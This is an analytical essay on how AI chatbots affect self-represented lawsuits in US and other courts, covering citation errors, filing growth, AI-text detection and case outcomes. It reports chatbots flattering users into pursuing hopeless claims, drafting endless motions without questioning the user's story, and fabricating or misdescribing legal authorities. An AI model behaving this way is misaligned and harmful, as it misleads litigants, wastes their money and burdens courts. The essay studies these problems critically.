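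Even the higher rate is much lower than GPT-3.5's, but the chance of at least one fabrication grows with the number of citations. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing a fabricated one at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document and cite less famous ones, which may partly explain the rise. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1, so the increase may not have lasted.

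Specialist tools that look up real cases also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. These products have since changed, but a newer model does not remove the errors by itself. In the main test by Das and colleagues, 8% to 36% of GPT-5's answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the body of law and the search method. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which a person who wrote several court filings admitted copying legal propositions from an AI tool on Westlaw, a major legal database, without checking them.

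As invented cases become rarer, misdescribed ones matter more. In a Pennsylvania defamation case that Liu and colleagues discuss, a lawyer cited a real decision for a point about identifying the defamatory words, which the decision did not address. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether each source supports the claim in the relevant court and at the relevant date. The worker's draft could quote a dissenting judge accurately and still mislead, because a dissent is not the law.

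Finding such an error requires reading the decision, and many self-represented litigants have neither a subscription to a legal database nor the training to use one. Some ask a second chatbot to check the first. Liu and colleagues tested this approach by planting errors in excerpts from real briefs. GPT-5, with access to search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors, but judging by its overall accuracy score, more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

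### Answering each ruling with another motion

Suppose the judge dismisses the worker's complaint, and the worker pastes the order into the chatbot and asks how to fight it. The chatbot can draft a motion for reconsideration, a request for permission to amend the complaint, a motion to disqualify the judge for bias and a notice of appeal. These all have proper uses. A motion for reconsideration, for example, lets a judge correct a clear error or consider evidence that was not available earlier. The judge will deny a motion that only repeats the complaint in new words, but the worker can then paste the denial into the chatbot and ask it to draft another filing.

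A lawyer would probably tell her to stop, but a chatbot may not, partly because she has asked how to respond and not whether she should. In the audit by Escher and colleagues, 81% of all responses suggested consulting a lawyer or legal aid organization, but only 38.8% of those from OpenAI's "chat-latest" model did. The referral rate fell between the first and second messages for 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. Newer models also seemed to make fewer referrals, but that trend was not statistically significant. Referral is an imperfect measure of what the worker needs, since a chatbot can recommend a lawyer and still draft the motion. A better measure would be how often chatbots tell people with hopeless cases to give up.

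Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesota man, was trying to regain his former home, and courts had already rejected his handwritten complaints. He then used ChatGPT and Claude to produce a typed federal lawsuit and 50 additional filings, according to *Thanks to AI, Folks Don't Think They Need Lawyers Anymore*, which summarizes a New York Times report. The court dismissed his case again. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT drafted dozens of filings for a woman whose case had already settled.

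Persistence is sometimes justified, so a chatbot that told every losing litigant to quit would sometimes give bad advice. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes the case of Amr Abouelmagd, who used ChatGPT to help write his many motions in an international custody dispute with his ex-wife. Neither of them had a lawyer. The case went from a federal court in Brooklyn to the Supreme Court, where Justice Sonia Sotomayor issued an order in his favor in December 2025.

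### Why better models may still produce hopeless claims

The worker's claim would fail even if the model never invented a case, because her manager was rude to everyone. Accurate citations would also remove a sign that might have made the judge more skeptical of the complaint. In Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026), Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge of a federal court in New York, recalled a brief that at first "seemed to make a lot of sense" but cited cases that did not exist. If the cases had been real, she would have had to find any weakness in the argument itself.

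Easier drafting could also change who decides to sue. Writing a complaint used to take so much effort that some people with weak claims gave up. *The New Pro Se* suggests that as drafting gets easier, a claim's merit may matter less in the decision to file. Litigants may not realize their claims are weak, because a sycophantic chatbot can make filing feel justified. Cohen-Sasson calls the result a "litigation-efficacy paradox", in which complaints look more formal and contain more citations without having more merit.

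Some ways of improving models may make this worse. Lou and Shin cite research in which training models to reason better made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they didn't have enough information. A model that scores higher on law exams could therefore be more likely to write a confident-sounding complaint from an incomplete account.

Until chatbots are trained to question a user's story, fabricated citations will probably decline faster than hopeless claims. The strongest reason to doubt this is that a model that reasons well about law should also be able to recognize a bad claim. The rising scores in the consultations run by Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are slowly getting better at this. But recognizing a bad claim helps only if the chatbot asks for the missing facts and tells the user plainly what they mean. AI companies could train their models to do this,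 as they have trained them to refuse less often.

### When someone else uses the chatbot

Some litigants file AI-written documents without knowing it. In *Gardner v. Nationstar Mortgage LLC*, a widow in Arizona faced foreclosure after taking over the household finances. A title company referred her to a business called Clearpoint, whose staff called themselves the "Litigation Team". She paid Clearpoint $1,000 a month from April 2024 to September 2025, about $18,000 in total, and filed the documents it prepared without understanding them. The lender's lawyers identified more than sixty instances of nonexistent cases, inapplicable law and misdescribed rulings in them.

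The judge, Michael Liburdi, ordered Gardner to explain the citations. She showed the papers to an attorney friend, learned what was wrong with them and told the court she intended to drop the case. She said she would rather spend her money on reinstating the loan. In January 2026, Liburdi referred the matter to the state bar and the Arizona attorney general. He was concerned that Clearpoint had practiced law without a license, used AI without telling Gardner and taken money she could have put toward the mortgage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Business Is Apparently Selling AI-Hallucination-Filled Documents to Unwary Litigants, Court Says*, which reproduces much of the order, notes that these allegations are unproven and that Clearpoint did not respond to its author's inquiries.

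If the allegations are true, the business resembled those of pseudolaw template sellers, who also charged desperate homeowners for worthless papers. AI makes this trade easier because a preparer can produce documents for each customer's case without knowing any law. Someone who uses a chatbot directly will often see a suggestion to consult a lawyer, but Gardner saw only finished documents from people she took to be qualified.

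### Clearer pleadings and overlooked rights

Some judges prefer AI-assisted filings. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she is "seeing better-drafted pleadings" and works through AI-assisted motions faster than ones that litigants write themselves. Documents from people without lawyers can be nearly indecipherable, and a judge can do more with an argument she understands. Braswell still has to watch for invented cases. She has also noticed that litigants who used to mumble when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence now answer confidently, having rehearsed with a chatbot. Scanlon, despite the brief that misled her, reported "better pleadings" and some better-informed responses to motions to dismiss. These are individual judges' impressions, and a clearer pleading isn't necessarily a stronger one, though a weak claim is easier to reject when it is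 stated clearly.

The benefits may be greatest for people who have trouble writing legal English. Zhong, an engineering manager at Google, used AI with his son to draft complaints in early 2025 and has had some early success. He told Law360 that AI is "a game changer" for people like him, who speak English as a second language and have no legal training. According to TechSpot, federal appeals judge Michael Scudder wrote that AI offers "great promise" for access to justice.

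Chatbots can also tell people about rights they did not know they had. An immigrant whose application has sat with the government for years may not know they can sue and ask a judge to order the agency to act. Kim describes a widely read Reddit post from December 2024 that explained how to draft such a suit with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, pay a lawyer $150 to polish it and file it in Vermont.

Debt collection may be the best case for using a chatbot. According to Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, more than 70% of people sued over debts lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the suits are meritless and responding is fairly simple. New York offers a checkbox form, but one box is for invoking "laches", the defense that the other side waited unreasonably long to sue. A chatbot can explain the term and ask when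 the debt arose.

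## How much filing has grown since 2022

More people are suing without lawyers in the US federal courts, as would be expected if chatbots make complaints easier to write. The courts received 41,490 self-represented civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, up from an earlier average of about 23,000. These figures come from a March 2026 paper by Shah and Levy that covers more than 4.5 million cases. It is harder to establish how many of the additional cases chatbots caused.

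### The federal count

Shah and Levy used two sets of records. The courts' administrative office publishes a yearly table of filings made with and without lawyers in each district. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, keeps a database that also gives each case's type and which side had no lawyer. The growth figures below come from the yearly table.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of non-prisoner civil cases |
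|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

ChatGPT came out two months into fiscal 2023, but the self-represented share of cases stayed flat that year. Self-represented cases were 18% above their average, but cases with lawyers were also above theirs. By 2025, the courts were receiving about 31,170 more civil cases a year than before AI, and 18,280 of those additional cases, or 59%, were self-represented.

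The case database gives higher shares, 14.1% in 2022 and 19.9% in 2025. This is probably because Shah and Levy removed consolidated mass litigation from it, and lawyers handle most of those cases. Both sources show a rise of five to six percentage points. *The New Pro Se*, which counts only plaintiffs without lawyers, found a similar increase, from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% after it.

Almost all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, who, unlike defendants, choose to go to court. They brought an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025. Over the same period, cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896.

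A preliminary check by Shah and Levy suggests that the same plaintiffs suing more often contributed little to the growth in filings compared with new litigants. They could match plaintiffs only by surname, so the check probably overstates repeat suing by counting two unrelated Smiths as one repeat plaintiff.

### New litigants or former clients

The added plaintiffs could be people who would otherwise not have sued or who would have hired a lawyer. Shah and Levy use a simple economic model to distinguish the two groups. In the model, hiring a lawyer is worth the expected award minus the lawyer's fee. Suing alone is worth a smaller expected award minus the value of the person's time and effort. People choose whichever option is worth more, and don't sue if both are worth less than zero.

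Suppose a lawyer charges $8,000, and a person values the effort of suing without one at $3,000, or $1,000 with a chatbot's help. The table applies these invented figures to two people with different claims.

| Option | Small claim | Larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a lawyer | $6,000 − $8,000 = −$2,000 | $12,000 − $8,000 = $4,000 |
| Sue alone without a chatbot | $2,000 − $3,000 = −$1,000 | $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000 |
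| Sue alone with a chatbot | $2,000 − $1,000 = $1,000 | $6,000 − $1,000 = $5,000 |

Without a chatbot, a person with a small claim does nothing, while a person with a larger claim hires a lawyer and sues. If a chatbot leads both to sue without a lawyer, only the person with the small claim adds a case to the court's workload. A low expected award can mean a weak claim or a strong claim to a small sum.

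In 2025, the number of cases with lawyers was about 7% above its average. It should have fallen if most of the new self-represented plaintiffs would otherwise have hired lawyers. New litigants therefore probably account for most of the growth in self-represented cases, although lawyers may have replaced the clients they lost.

### "Simple" and "complex" cases

A chatbot should help most where writing the complaint is most of the work. To test this, Shah and Levy ranked 86 categories of cases by how often people went without a lawyer before 2022. They split the ranking into two groups, each with about half of all cases, and called the group with more self-representation "simple" and the other "complex". The simple group includes general civil rights suits (51% self-represented before 2022), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The complex group includes insurance disputes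 (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%).

After 2022, the self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. Shah and Levy got a similar result when they split the ranking at other points.

The labels "simple" and "complex" are loose, because people may go without a lawyer for reasons unrelated to how difficult the law is. Antitrust and racketeering suits count as simple, while car accident claims count as complex, probably because injury lawyers readily take them for a share of the award. Still, the groups differ in ways that matter for chatbots. The federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for categories that make up 63% of simple cases and none of the complex ones. In 30% of complex cases, compared with 6% of simple ones, the plaintiff asks a judge to review or correct an earlier decision, such as a denial of benefits. Telling a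 story well isn't enough in those cases, because the plaintiff has to find an error in an existing record.

Percentage points can make the contrast between the groups look larger than it is. If self-represented cases doubled in every category, a category that started at 30% would gain far more points than one that started at 4%. Shah and Levy's docket data, which cover 54 of the 94 districts, suggest that self-represented cases grew by similar proportions in both groups. Dividing the docket entries per court by the entries per case gives a rough number of self-represented cases. By the spring of 2025, it was almost 90% above its earlier level in the simple group and about 80% above it in the complex group.

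Growth varied between narrower categories. *The New Pro Se* found that the self-represented share rose by more than seven percentage points in civil rights cases, hardly changed in intellectual property cases, and fell in Social Security cases. But the split between simple and complex cases is weaker evidence about chatbots than it appears.

### Almost every state, and especially Vermont

Shah and Levy also compared each state's 2025 total with its busiest year between 2005 and 2022. All but six states exceeded that earlier peak, and only 14 of the 94 districts fell short of theirs. Growth this widespread can't be explained by a local change, such as one courthouse making it easier to sue, but any national change could have produced it.

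The increase was most extreme in Vermont, where the federal court went from about 45 self-represented cases a year to 307 in fiscal 2023 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the added cases were mandamus suits like those in the Reddit post about Copilot, in which immigrants ask a court to order a decision on their long-delayed applications. Applicants chose Vermont because its court is small and fast and the rules allowed them to sue the immigration agency's director there.

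Starting in 2023, applicants shared online instructions for filing these suits, including how to draft them with AI. The Reddit post appeared in December 2024, after the busiest year had ended, so the method it described was already established.

Vermont shows most clearly how chatbots can add cases, but chatbots were only part of the cause. The immigration backlog gave people a reason to sue, and they learned where to sue and whom to name from the shared instructions. A good template might have been enough without chatbots, since followers of pseudolaw filed from templates for decades.

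The episode had little effect on the national figures. Without Vermont, the self-represented share in the case database would have been 19.6% in 2025 instead of 19.9%. But it complicates the split between simple and complex cases, because Shah and Levy's method counts these suits as complex. Most people who brought such immigration cases before 2022 had lawyers, but a suit is not very complex if anyone can copy it from an online guide.

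### Looking for AI text in federal complaints

Filing counts cannot show whether anyone used AI, so Shah and Levy also checked complaints for AI-generated text using Pangram, a commercial detector. A detector scores each document by looking for patterns more common in AI writing than in human writing, such as too many dashes or certain word choices. It can flag text that a person wrote (a false positive) or miss text that AI wrote (a false negative).

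For each year from 2019 to 2026, Shah and Levy picked a random day and then a random civil case from that day, and repeated this until they had 200 complaints. They removed the header that the court's computer system adds and gave the rest to Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. After that, the share it flagged rose every year:

- 1.0% in 2023
- 3.5% in 2024
- 10.5% in 2025
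- 18.0% in early 2026

Because the sample includes only 200 complaints a year, the true 2026 figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. Even the low end is far above the rate before ChatGPT.

The sample includes lawyers' complaints and has too few from self-represented people. It comes from a free online archive that relies on a browser extension called RECAP, which uploads a copy of each document its users open in the federal courts' online records system. These users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers, who have little reason to open a complaint that a stranger wrote without a lawyer. If self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share of complaints with AI text is higher than 18%. This shortage also makes it hard to test self-represented complaints alone.

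### A better-calibrated test in California

Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and RegLab, which studies regulation and governance, examined complaints from four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* described the study in November 2026. It also showed that AI detectors can be unreliable. Depending on the settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County.

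AI-written text is hard to detect in legal writing because lawyers' narrow vocabulary and standard phrases make human and AI drafts look more alike. Commercial detectors may also have been trained on few legal documents. To choose the right settings, the researchers needed court filings they knew AI had written.

The researchers used nearly 1,000 filings that cited invented cases, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). They found the filings in a database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It lists cases in which judges accused someone of citing fictitious decisions or admonished them for it. A filing full of invented cases almost certainly came from a chatbot, even if nobody admits it. The researchers combined these filings with comparison documents to make a test collection called PhantomDocket.

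They then developed a method called ScoreMix to interpret a detector's scores. It estimates how many new complaints are more like the filings with invented cases than like filings from before ChatGPT. It does not rely on a cutoff that the detector's maker chose for other kinds of writing.

With this method, the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. San Francisco's share was also above a third, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). These figures exclude debt collection cases. Focal News reports that the share among self-represented litigants in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while about a third of lawyers' complaints showed signs of AI.

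The researchers call their estimates conservative. People who cite invented cases have often pasted in a chatbot's answer without checking it, so a filing by someone who carefully rewrites an AI draft may look more like one from 2021. Stanford HAI also reports that existing detectors, including Pangram, either failed to spot AI text automatically or needed extensive tuning. This is a second reason, besides the shortage of self-represented complaints, that Shah and Levy's 18% may be too low.

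The California study measures how people write complaints, not how many they file. If everyone who used to draft complaints at a library now used a chatbot, the share written with AI would rise sharply even if the number of cases stayed the same. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, told reporters that many self-represented litigants are using AI in place of library visits and web searches.

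### Other state courts and Australia

State courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, usually with lower fees and simpler rules than federal courts. Shah and Levy predict that chatbots will have a larger effect in state courts. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, said in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* that court administrators do not know for certain whether AI is bringing in more cases.

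Robinson noticed that contract cases were rising while injury and real estate cases were not. She knew of nothing in the economy that would explain the difference and suggested that AI might. However, many contract cases come from debt collection agencies, which file in bulk and may be using AI themselves. The rise could therefore mean that more people without lawyers are being sued, rather than that more people are suing on their own.

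Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases brought by self-represented people in fiscal 2025–26, up from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). This one-year increase of 80% is about as large as the US federal courts' increase over their long-run average. The Australian figures do not link the rise to AI, and a comparison of only two years could reflect one unusual year.

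### Did chatbots cause the growth?

Shah and Levy could only compare recent filings with earlier ones in the same courts. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so they could not compare how often people with and without it sued. They say they have not identified a causal effect, but they find the figures "difficult to rationalize without generative AI playing a role". In their conclusion, they go further and call the increase "technology-driven".

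Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the data do not support so strong a conclusion. Its main alternative explanation is economic strain. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more lower-income borrowers were falling behind on payments. The response points out that people who cannot pay a credit card bill get sued and cannot afford a lawyer either.

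The economic explanation fits the federal data poorly, because people sued over debts are defendants, and the number of federal cases with a self-represented defendant fell. Economic strain could still create more plaintiffs, such as people challenging firings or foreclosures. But Robinson looked at state contract cases, where debt suits should show up most clearly, and saw no economic cause for the rise in those cases.

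Georgetown Law also notes that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The case database suggests that this early rise was a recovery from the pandemic. The self-represented share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, returned to 14.1% in 2022, and rose above that level only after 2022. *The New Pro Se* likewise found that the share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterward.

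The Great Recession is a better argument for the economic explanation. From 2008 to 2012, before generative AI chatbots were available, self-represented filings rose by 42% and their share went from 10% to 14%. Shah and Levy are therefore wrong to describe the earlier share as unperturbed by the recession. But the recent increase is faster. Self-represented cases grew by 52% from 2023 to 2025, without an economic crisis on the scale of 2008. The response understates this growth by calling it a "6% jump", when the share rose by six percentage points from 11%.

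Federal policy may explain part of the growth in 2025. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had frozen new litigation. People who might once have relied on these agencies may have sued on their own. A federal court staff attorney in Minnesota, quoted in the New York Times, saw about 50% more non-prisoner filings from around March 2025. That is one person's impression of one court, but it is consistent with the national jump that year. The policy changes cannot explain the growth in 2024, when the self-represented share had already risen by three points.

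The types of case that grew do little to settle the dispute, because either economic hardship or chatbots could explain growth in simpler cases such as consumer credit and foreclosure. Georgetown Law points out that people involved in those cases tend to be poorer than those who own patents or sue over securities.

The evidence that litigants use AI is much stronger. The response objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal text, and that detectors too often flag people who learned English as a second language. But the 800 complaints from before 2023 are a test on legal text, and Pangram flagged only one. This is weaker evidence of its accuracy on complaints by self-represented people, who are scarce in the sample. The response wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as filed by self-represented people. It also cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text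 cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%, but missing AI text would make the estimates of AI use too low.

Using AI to write a complaint does not mean that AI caused the lawsuit. Donald Sauve, the Minnesota man trying to regain his home, had filed handwritten complaints before he used ChatGPT. *The New Pro Se* attributes about 14% of the self-represented complaints it examined that did not use a court form to AI drafting, while added cases make up about a third of all self-represented filings since ChatGPT's release. Some of the new plaintiffs may have asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then written the complaint themselves. Others may have edited the draft enough to escape detection, or had reasons to sue that were unrelated to AI.

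Chatbots are still the most likely cause of much of the growth. The increase began after they arrived, continued as more people used them, and came from people who chose to sue. Debt is a poor explanation for the shift toward plaintiffs, and the policy changes came too late to have started it. But no one has a reliable estimate of how many of the roughly 18,000 added federal cases a year would not have been filed without AI. A better test would compare places where people took up chatbots at different speeds. Shah and Levy did not have the detailed usage data for this, but AI companies could count the legal questions from each region and let researchers check whether lawsuits followed.

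## Whether the added cases are weaker

The outcomes of recent cases suggest that the added claims are at most somewhat weaker than the ones courts already received. If chatbots have removed most of the work of writing a complaint, the added claims should be weaker on average, because people who once had too little to gain from suing may now sue.

### The decision to sue

A person who cares only about money should sue if the chance of winning times the award is more than the cost. The lowest chance worth acting on is therefore the cost divided by the award.

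Suppose the warehouse worker has a $20,000 claim. She has to pay the $405 filing fee, and she values the time and effort of writing the complaint at $2,000. She should sue only if her chance of winning is above $2,405 ÷ $20,000, or about 12%. If a chatbot writes the complaint for free, the threshold falls to $405 ÷ $20,000, or about 2%. If the court also waives the fee, any chance of winning is enough.

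Now imagine 100 people with $20,000 claims, whose chances of winning range evenly from 0% to 40%.

| Group | People who sue | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Without a chatbot | 70 | 26% |
| Added by free drafting | 25 | 7% |
| With a chatbot | 95 | 21% |

The added plaintiffs all have chances between 2% and 12%, so they lower the average. But in the example, every claim is worth the same amount. For a $5,000 claim, the threshold falls from 48% to 8%, so free drafting also brings in people with a good chance of winning a small sum. The prediction that added cases have a lower chance of success holds only among claims of similar size.

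### What the calculation leaves out

Many plaintiffs do not weigh costs and odds this way. At the 4% success rate that the ABA Journal reported for self-represented plaintiffs before chatbots, a $20,000 claim is worth $800, so a typical plaintiff facing a cost of $2,405 should not have sued unless she expected a settlement. The odds may be even worse in employment cases. The legal analytics company Lex Machina found that self-represented plaintiffs lose more than 40 of these cases on the merits for each one they win, according to *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* (2026). They also settle far less often, partly because they expect unrealistic damages.

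The plaintiff's decision therefore depends on the chance she believes she has. If a sycophantic chatbot convinces her that a 1% chance is 30%, she will sue even if drafting costs $2,000. Such suits lower the average strength of filed cases, while a chatbot that alerts her to a valid claim she had overlooked raises it.

Some people sue out of anger or principle. If the worker would pay $3,000 just to make her manager answer her in court, she would have sued before chatbots even with no chance of winning, so free drafting does not change her decision. The angriest plaintiffs were probably suing already, so the people who sue only because drafting is free may care more about their chances of winning.

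Cohen-Sasson told Law360 that chatbots have removed two filters on weak claims, the work of drafting (the "friction filter") and the lawyer who tells a client that the case is bad. Both filters also stopped good claims. Drafting was hardest for people who write English poorly or have little free time, whatever the merit of their claims. Lawyers also turn down cases for reasons other than merit. Nan Zhong, the Google manager who drafted complaints with AI, had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations to discuss suing four universities that rejected his son. Some did not want to take on institutions with far more resources, and others worried about receiving threats. Zhong has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

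### How cases ended before and after chatbots

Shah and Levy also expected easier filing to bring in weaker cases. They tested this by comparing how self-represented cases ended before and after chatbots became available.

Recent cases are hard to compare with older ones because many are still open. Suppose half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18. Among cases filed nine months ago, only the quick ones have ended. If quick endings are mostly dismissals, judges will seem to be dismissing a larger share of cases than they used to, even if nothing has changed. Shah and Levy therefore counted only outcomes reached within 180 days of filing, and left out cases filed too recently to be followed for that long.

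| Outcome within 180 days | Before chatbots | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of cases has not detectably changed. Georgetown Law's response to their paper suggests that outcomes may be improving, since losses fell and settlements rose. The response omits the rise in dismissals, which offset half of the fall in losses. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%.

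The added cases make up only about a third of self-represented filings since ChatGPT's release, so they could differ from earlier cases by more than the small change in the average suggests. If judges still dismissed 60% of the kinds of cases they used to receive, they must have dismissed about 69% of the added ones to reach 63% overall. By this measure, the added cases are noticeably weaker. But by the same arithmetic, only about 1% of the added cases ended in a loss, compared with 19% of earlier ones. That is hard to believe, so the way courts close or record cases has probably changed too, which makes the 69% only a rough guess.

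Judges can dismiss a hopeless complaint without a hearing, so an influx of them should raise the share of cases that close quickly. Shah and Levy found that the share closing within 180 days was about the same as in 2015–2019. However, busier judges may be taking longer to reach each complaint, which would cancel out the effect.

The 180-day window also leaves out most cases. By the spring of 2025, about 11,000 new self-represented cases were filed per quarter, while a little over 4,000 per quarter ended within 180 days. Claims strong enough to reach discovery usually take longer, so the figures are of little use in judging whether chatbots have added strong cases.

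### Complaints that look AI-written

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that look AI-written with other complaints from the same period. The study used the text of 12,842 complaints filed by self-represented litigants from fiscal year 2018 to 2025. It covered civil rights cases and "other statutory" cases, a catch-all category for suits under federal statutes, because self-representation had grown most in those two groups. Cohen-Sasson matched 97% of the complaints to court records of how each case ended.

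Cohen-Sasson measured three features of style to decide which complaints looked AI-written. The first is sentences of similar length, which AI text tends to have. The second is the use of words that AI uses unusually often. The third is a varied vocabulary. To measure it, a program counts the different words in every run of 50 consecutive words, divides each count by 50 and averages the results. A run with 40 different words scores 0.8.

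The measure gives each complaint a percentile rank on each of three features and flags the complaint if the ranks average more than 75. For example, a complaint at the 90th, 80th and 60th percentiles averages about 77, so it counts as AI-flagged.

Some people write this way without AI, so the measure flags some complaints filed before ChatGPT's release. Cohen-Sasson therefore treats only the increase since then as a sign of AI. The flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and by 4.3 points among complaints on court forms, where standard wording makes the writer's style harder to detect. The main comparison uses only freely written complaints.

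The share of flagged complaints rose closely in step with ChatGPT's weekly users, but almost anything that grew steadily from 2023 to 2025 would have done the same. The overlap among the three features is better evidence. The share of complaints with all three rose from 2.1% to 8.3%. The 8.3% is 2.6 times what we would expect if the features were unrelated, up from 1.3 times before ChatGPT. A common cause such as chatbot drafting would explain this.

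| Freely written complaints filed since ChatGPT | AI-flagged | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints had more citations but did worse. The difference in win rates is too uncertain to support a conclusion, because it compares about 3 wins in 47 judgments for flagged cases with 28 in 333 for the others, and one more flagged win would have erased it. The difference in dismissal rates is based on 406 flagged cases and 1,911 others, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 percentage points.

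Timing may explain part of the gap. Cohen-Sasson could include only closed cases and did not use a fixed window like Shah and Levy's. AI use grew over the period, so flagged complaints are newer on average. A complaint from early 2023 had more than two years to reach a settlement or judgment, but one from the summer of 2025 could appear in the data only if it ended within months. Cases that end early are often dismissed, so flagged complaints could have a higher dismissal rate even if they were as strong as the others. Comparing complaints filed in the same quarter, over the same number of days, would remove most of this bias.

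The measure also misses people who edited the AI's draft or used AI only for research or translation. AI drafting was common in Stanford HAI's California study, so many of Cohen-Sasson's unflagged complaints could have involved a chatbot too. The comparison may partly be between people who pasted in a chatbot's draft and people who revised it, and careless litigants would probably do worse with or without AI.

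### Why the two findings are compatible

Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes, while Cohen-Sasson found that AI-flagged complaints do worse. Both can be right, because flagged complaints are a small share of the total. If judges dismiss 53.6% of ordinary complaints and 61.1% of flagged ones, and 16% of complaints are flagged, the overall dismissal rate is 54.8%, only 1.2 points above the rate for ordinary complaints. If the flagged share is anywhere from 14% to 18%, the difference is between 1.1 and 1.4 points, well within the three-point increase that Shah and Levy observed.

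Neither study isolates the added cases. Shah and Levy count them together with cases people would have brought anyway, and Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints probably include some from people who, like Donald Sauve, were already suing without AI. The added cases are probably slightly weaker on average, but a large number of hopeless claims should have raised dismissals by more than three points.

### Who the new plaintiffs are

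Cohen-Sasson's data support Shah and Levy's preliminary finding that repeat plaintiffs contributed little to the growth. Among freely written complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, 79.4% of the AI-flagged ones came from first-time filers, compared with 70.2% of the others. "First-time" means the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, so someone who had sued repeatedly in state court would still count as a first-time filer. But the true difference may be larger, because flagged complaints are newer and their plaintiffs had more time to appear in the sample beforehand.

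The new plaintiffs also seem less likely to be poor. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterward. If these percentages apply to Cohen-Sasson's filing counts, plaintiffs without a waiver rose from about 2,400 to 4,100 a quarter, accounting for about 75% of the total growth. AI-flagged complaints were slightly more likely than others to have a waiver (27.3% versus 24.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

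This contradicts the simple calculation, in which free drafting lowers the threshold most for people who do not have to pay the fee. Perhaps people with more money adopted chatbots sooner, or were already closer to suing. Most of the added plaintiffs were willing to pay $405, which suggests that they took their claims seriously, but people can be just as serious about hopeless claims.

The shift may also make the added cases look stronger than they are. Courts give fee-waived cases extra screening, and a smaller share of self-represented cases now gets it. That alone should have lowered the dismissal rate, but the rate rose slightly.

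### Does dismissal measure merit?

Judges dismiss some cases for reasons that have little to do with whether the plaintiff was wronged. Cohen-Sasson counts cases dismissed because the plaintiff stopped pursuing them, because the court lacked jurisdiction, and for "other" reasons. The "other" group accounts for most of the gap between flagged and unflagged complaints, and it does not separate frivolous claims from good ones that the plaintiff explained badly.

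A good claim can fail because it is badly drafted. James Tyminski, an Ohio defense lawyer, told Law360 about a self-represented plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the whole case. Tyminski's firm represents the defendant, but he thought that with a lawyer "she would have recovered something". If this happens often, the higher dismissal rate of AI-flagged complaints partly reflects chatbots' drafting rather than the merits of the underlying claims.

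Dismissal rates also depend on the legal standard, so a stricter test can raise them without any change in the claims. Cohen-Sasson cites research showing that judges dismissed more complaints from self-represented and civil rights plaintiffs after Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009 required complaints to be factually plausible.

Settlements are no clearer, since a defendant may settle because the claim is good or because a small payment costs less than a lawyer. Someone who sues to make the immigration authorities decide a delayed application gets what she sued for if they decide it, even if she then drops the case without a judgment.

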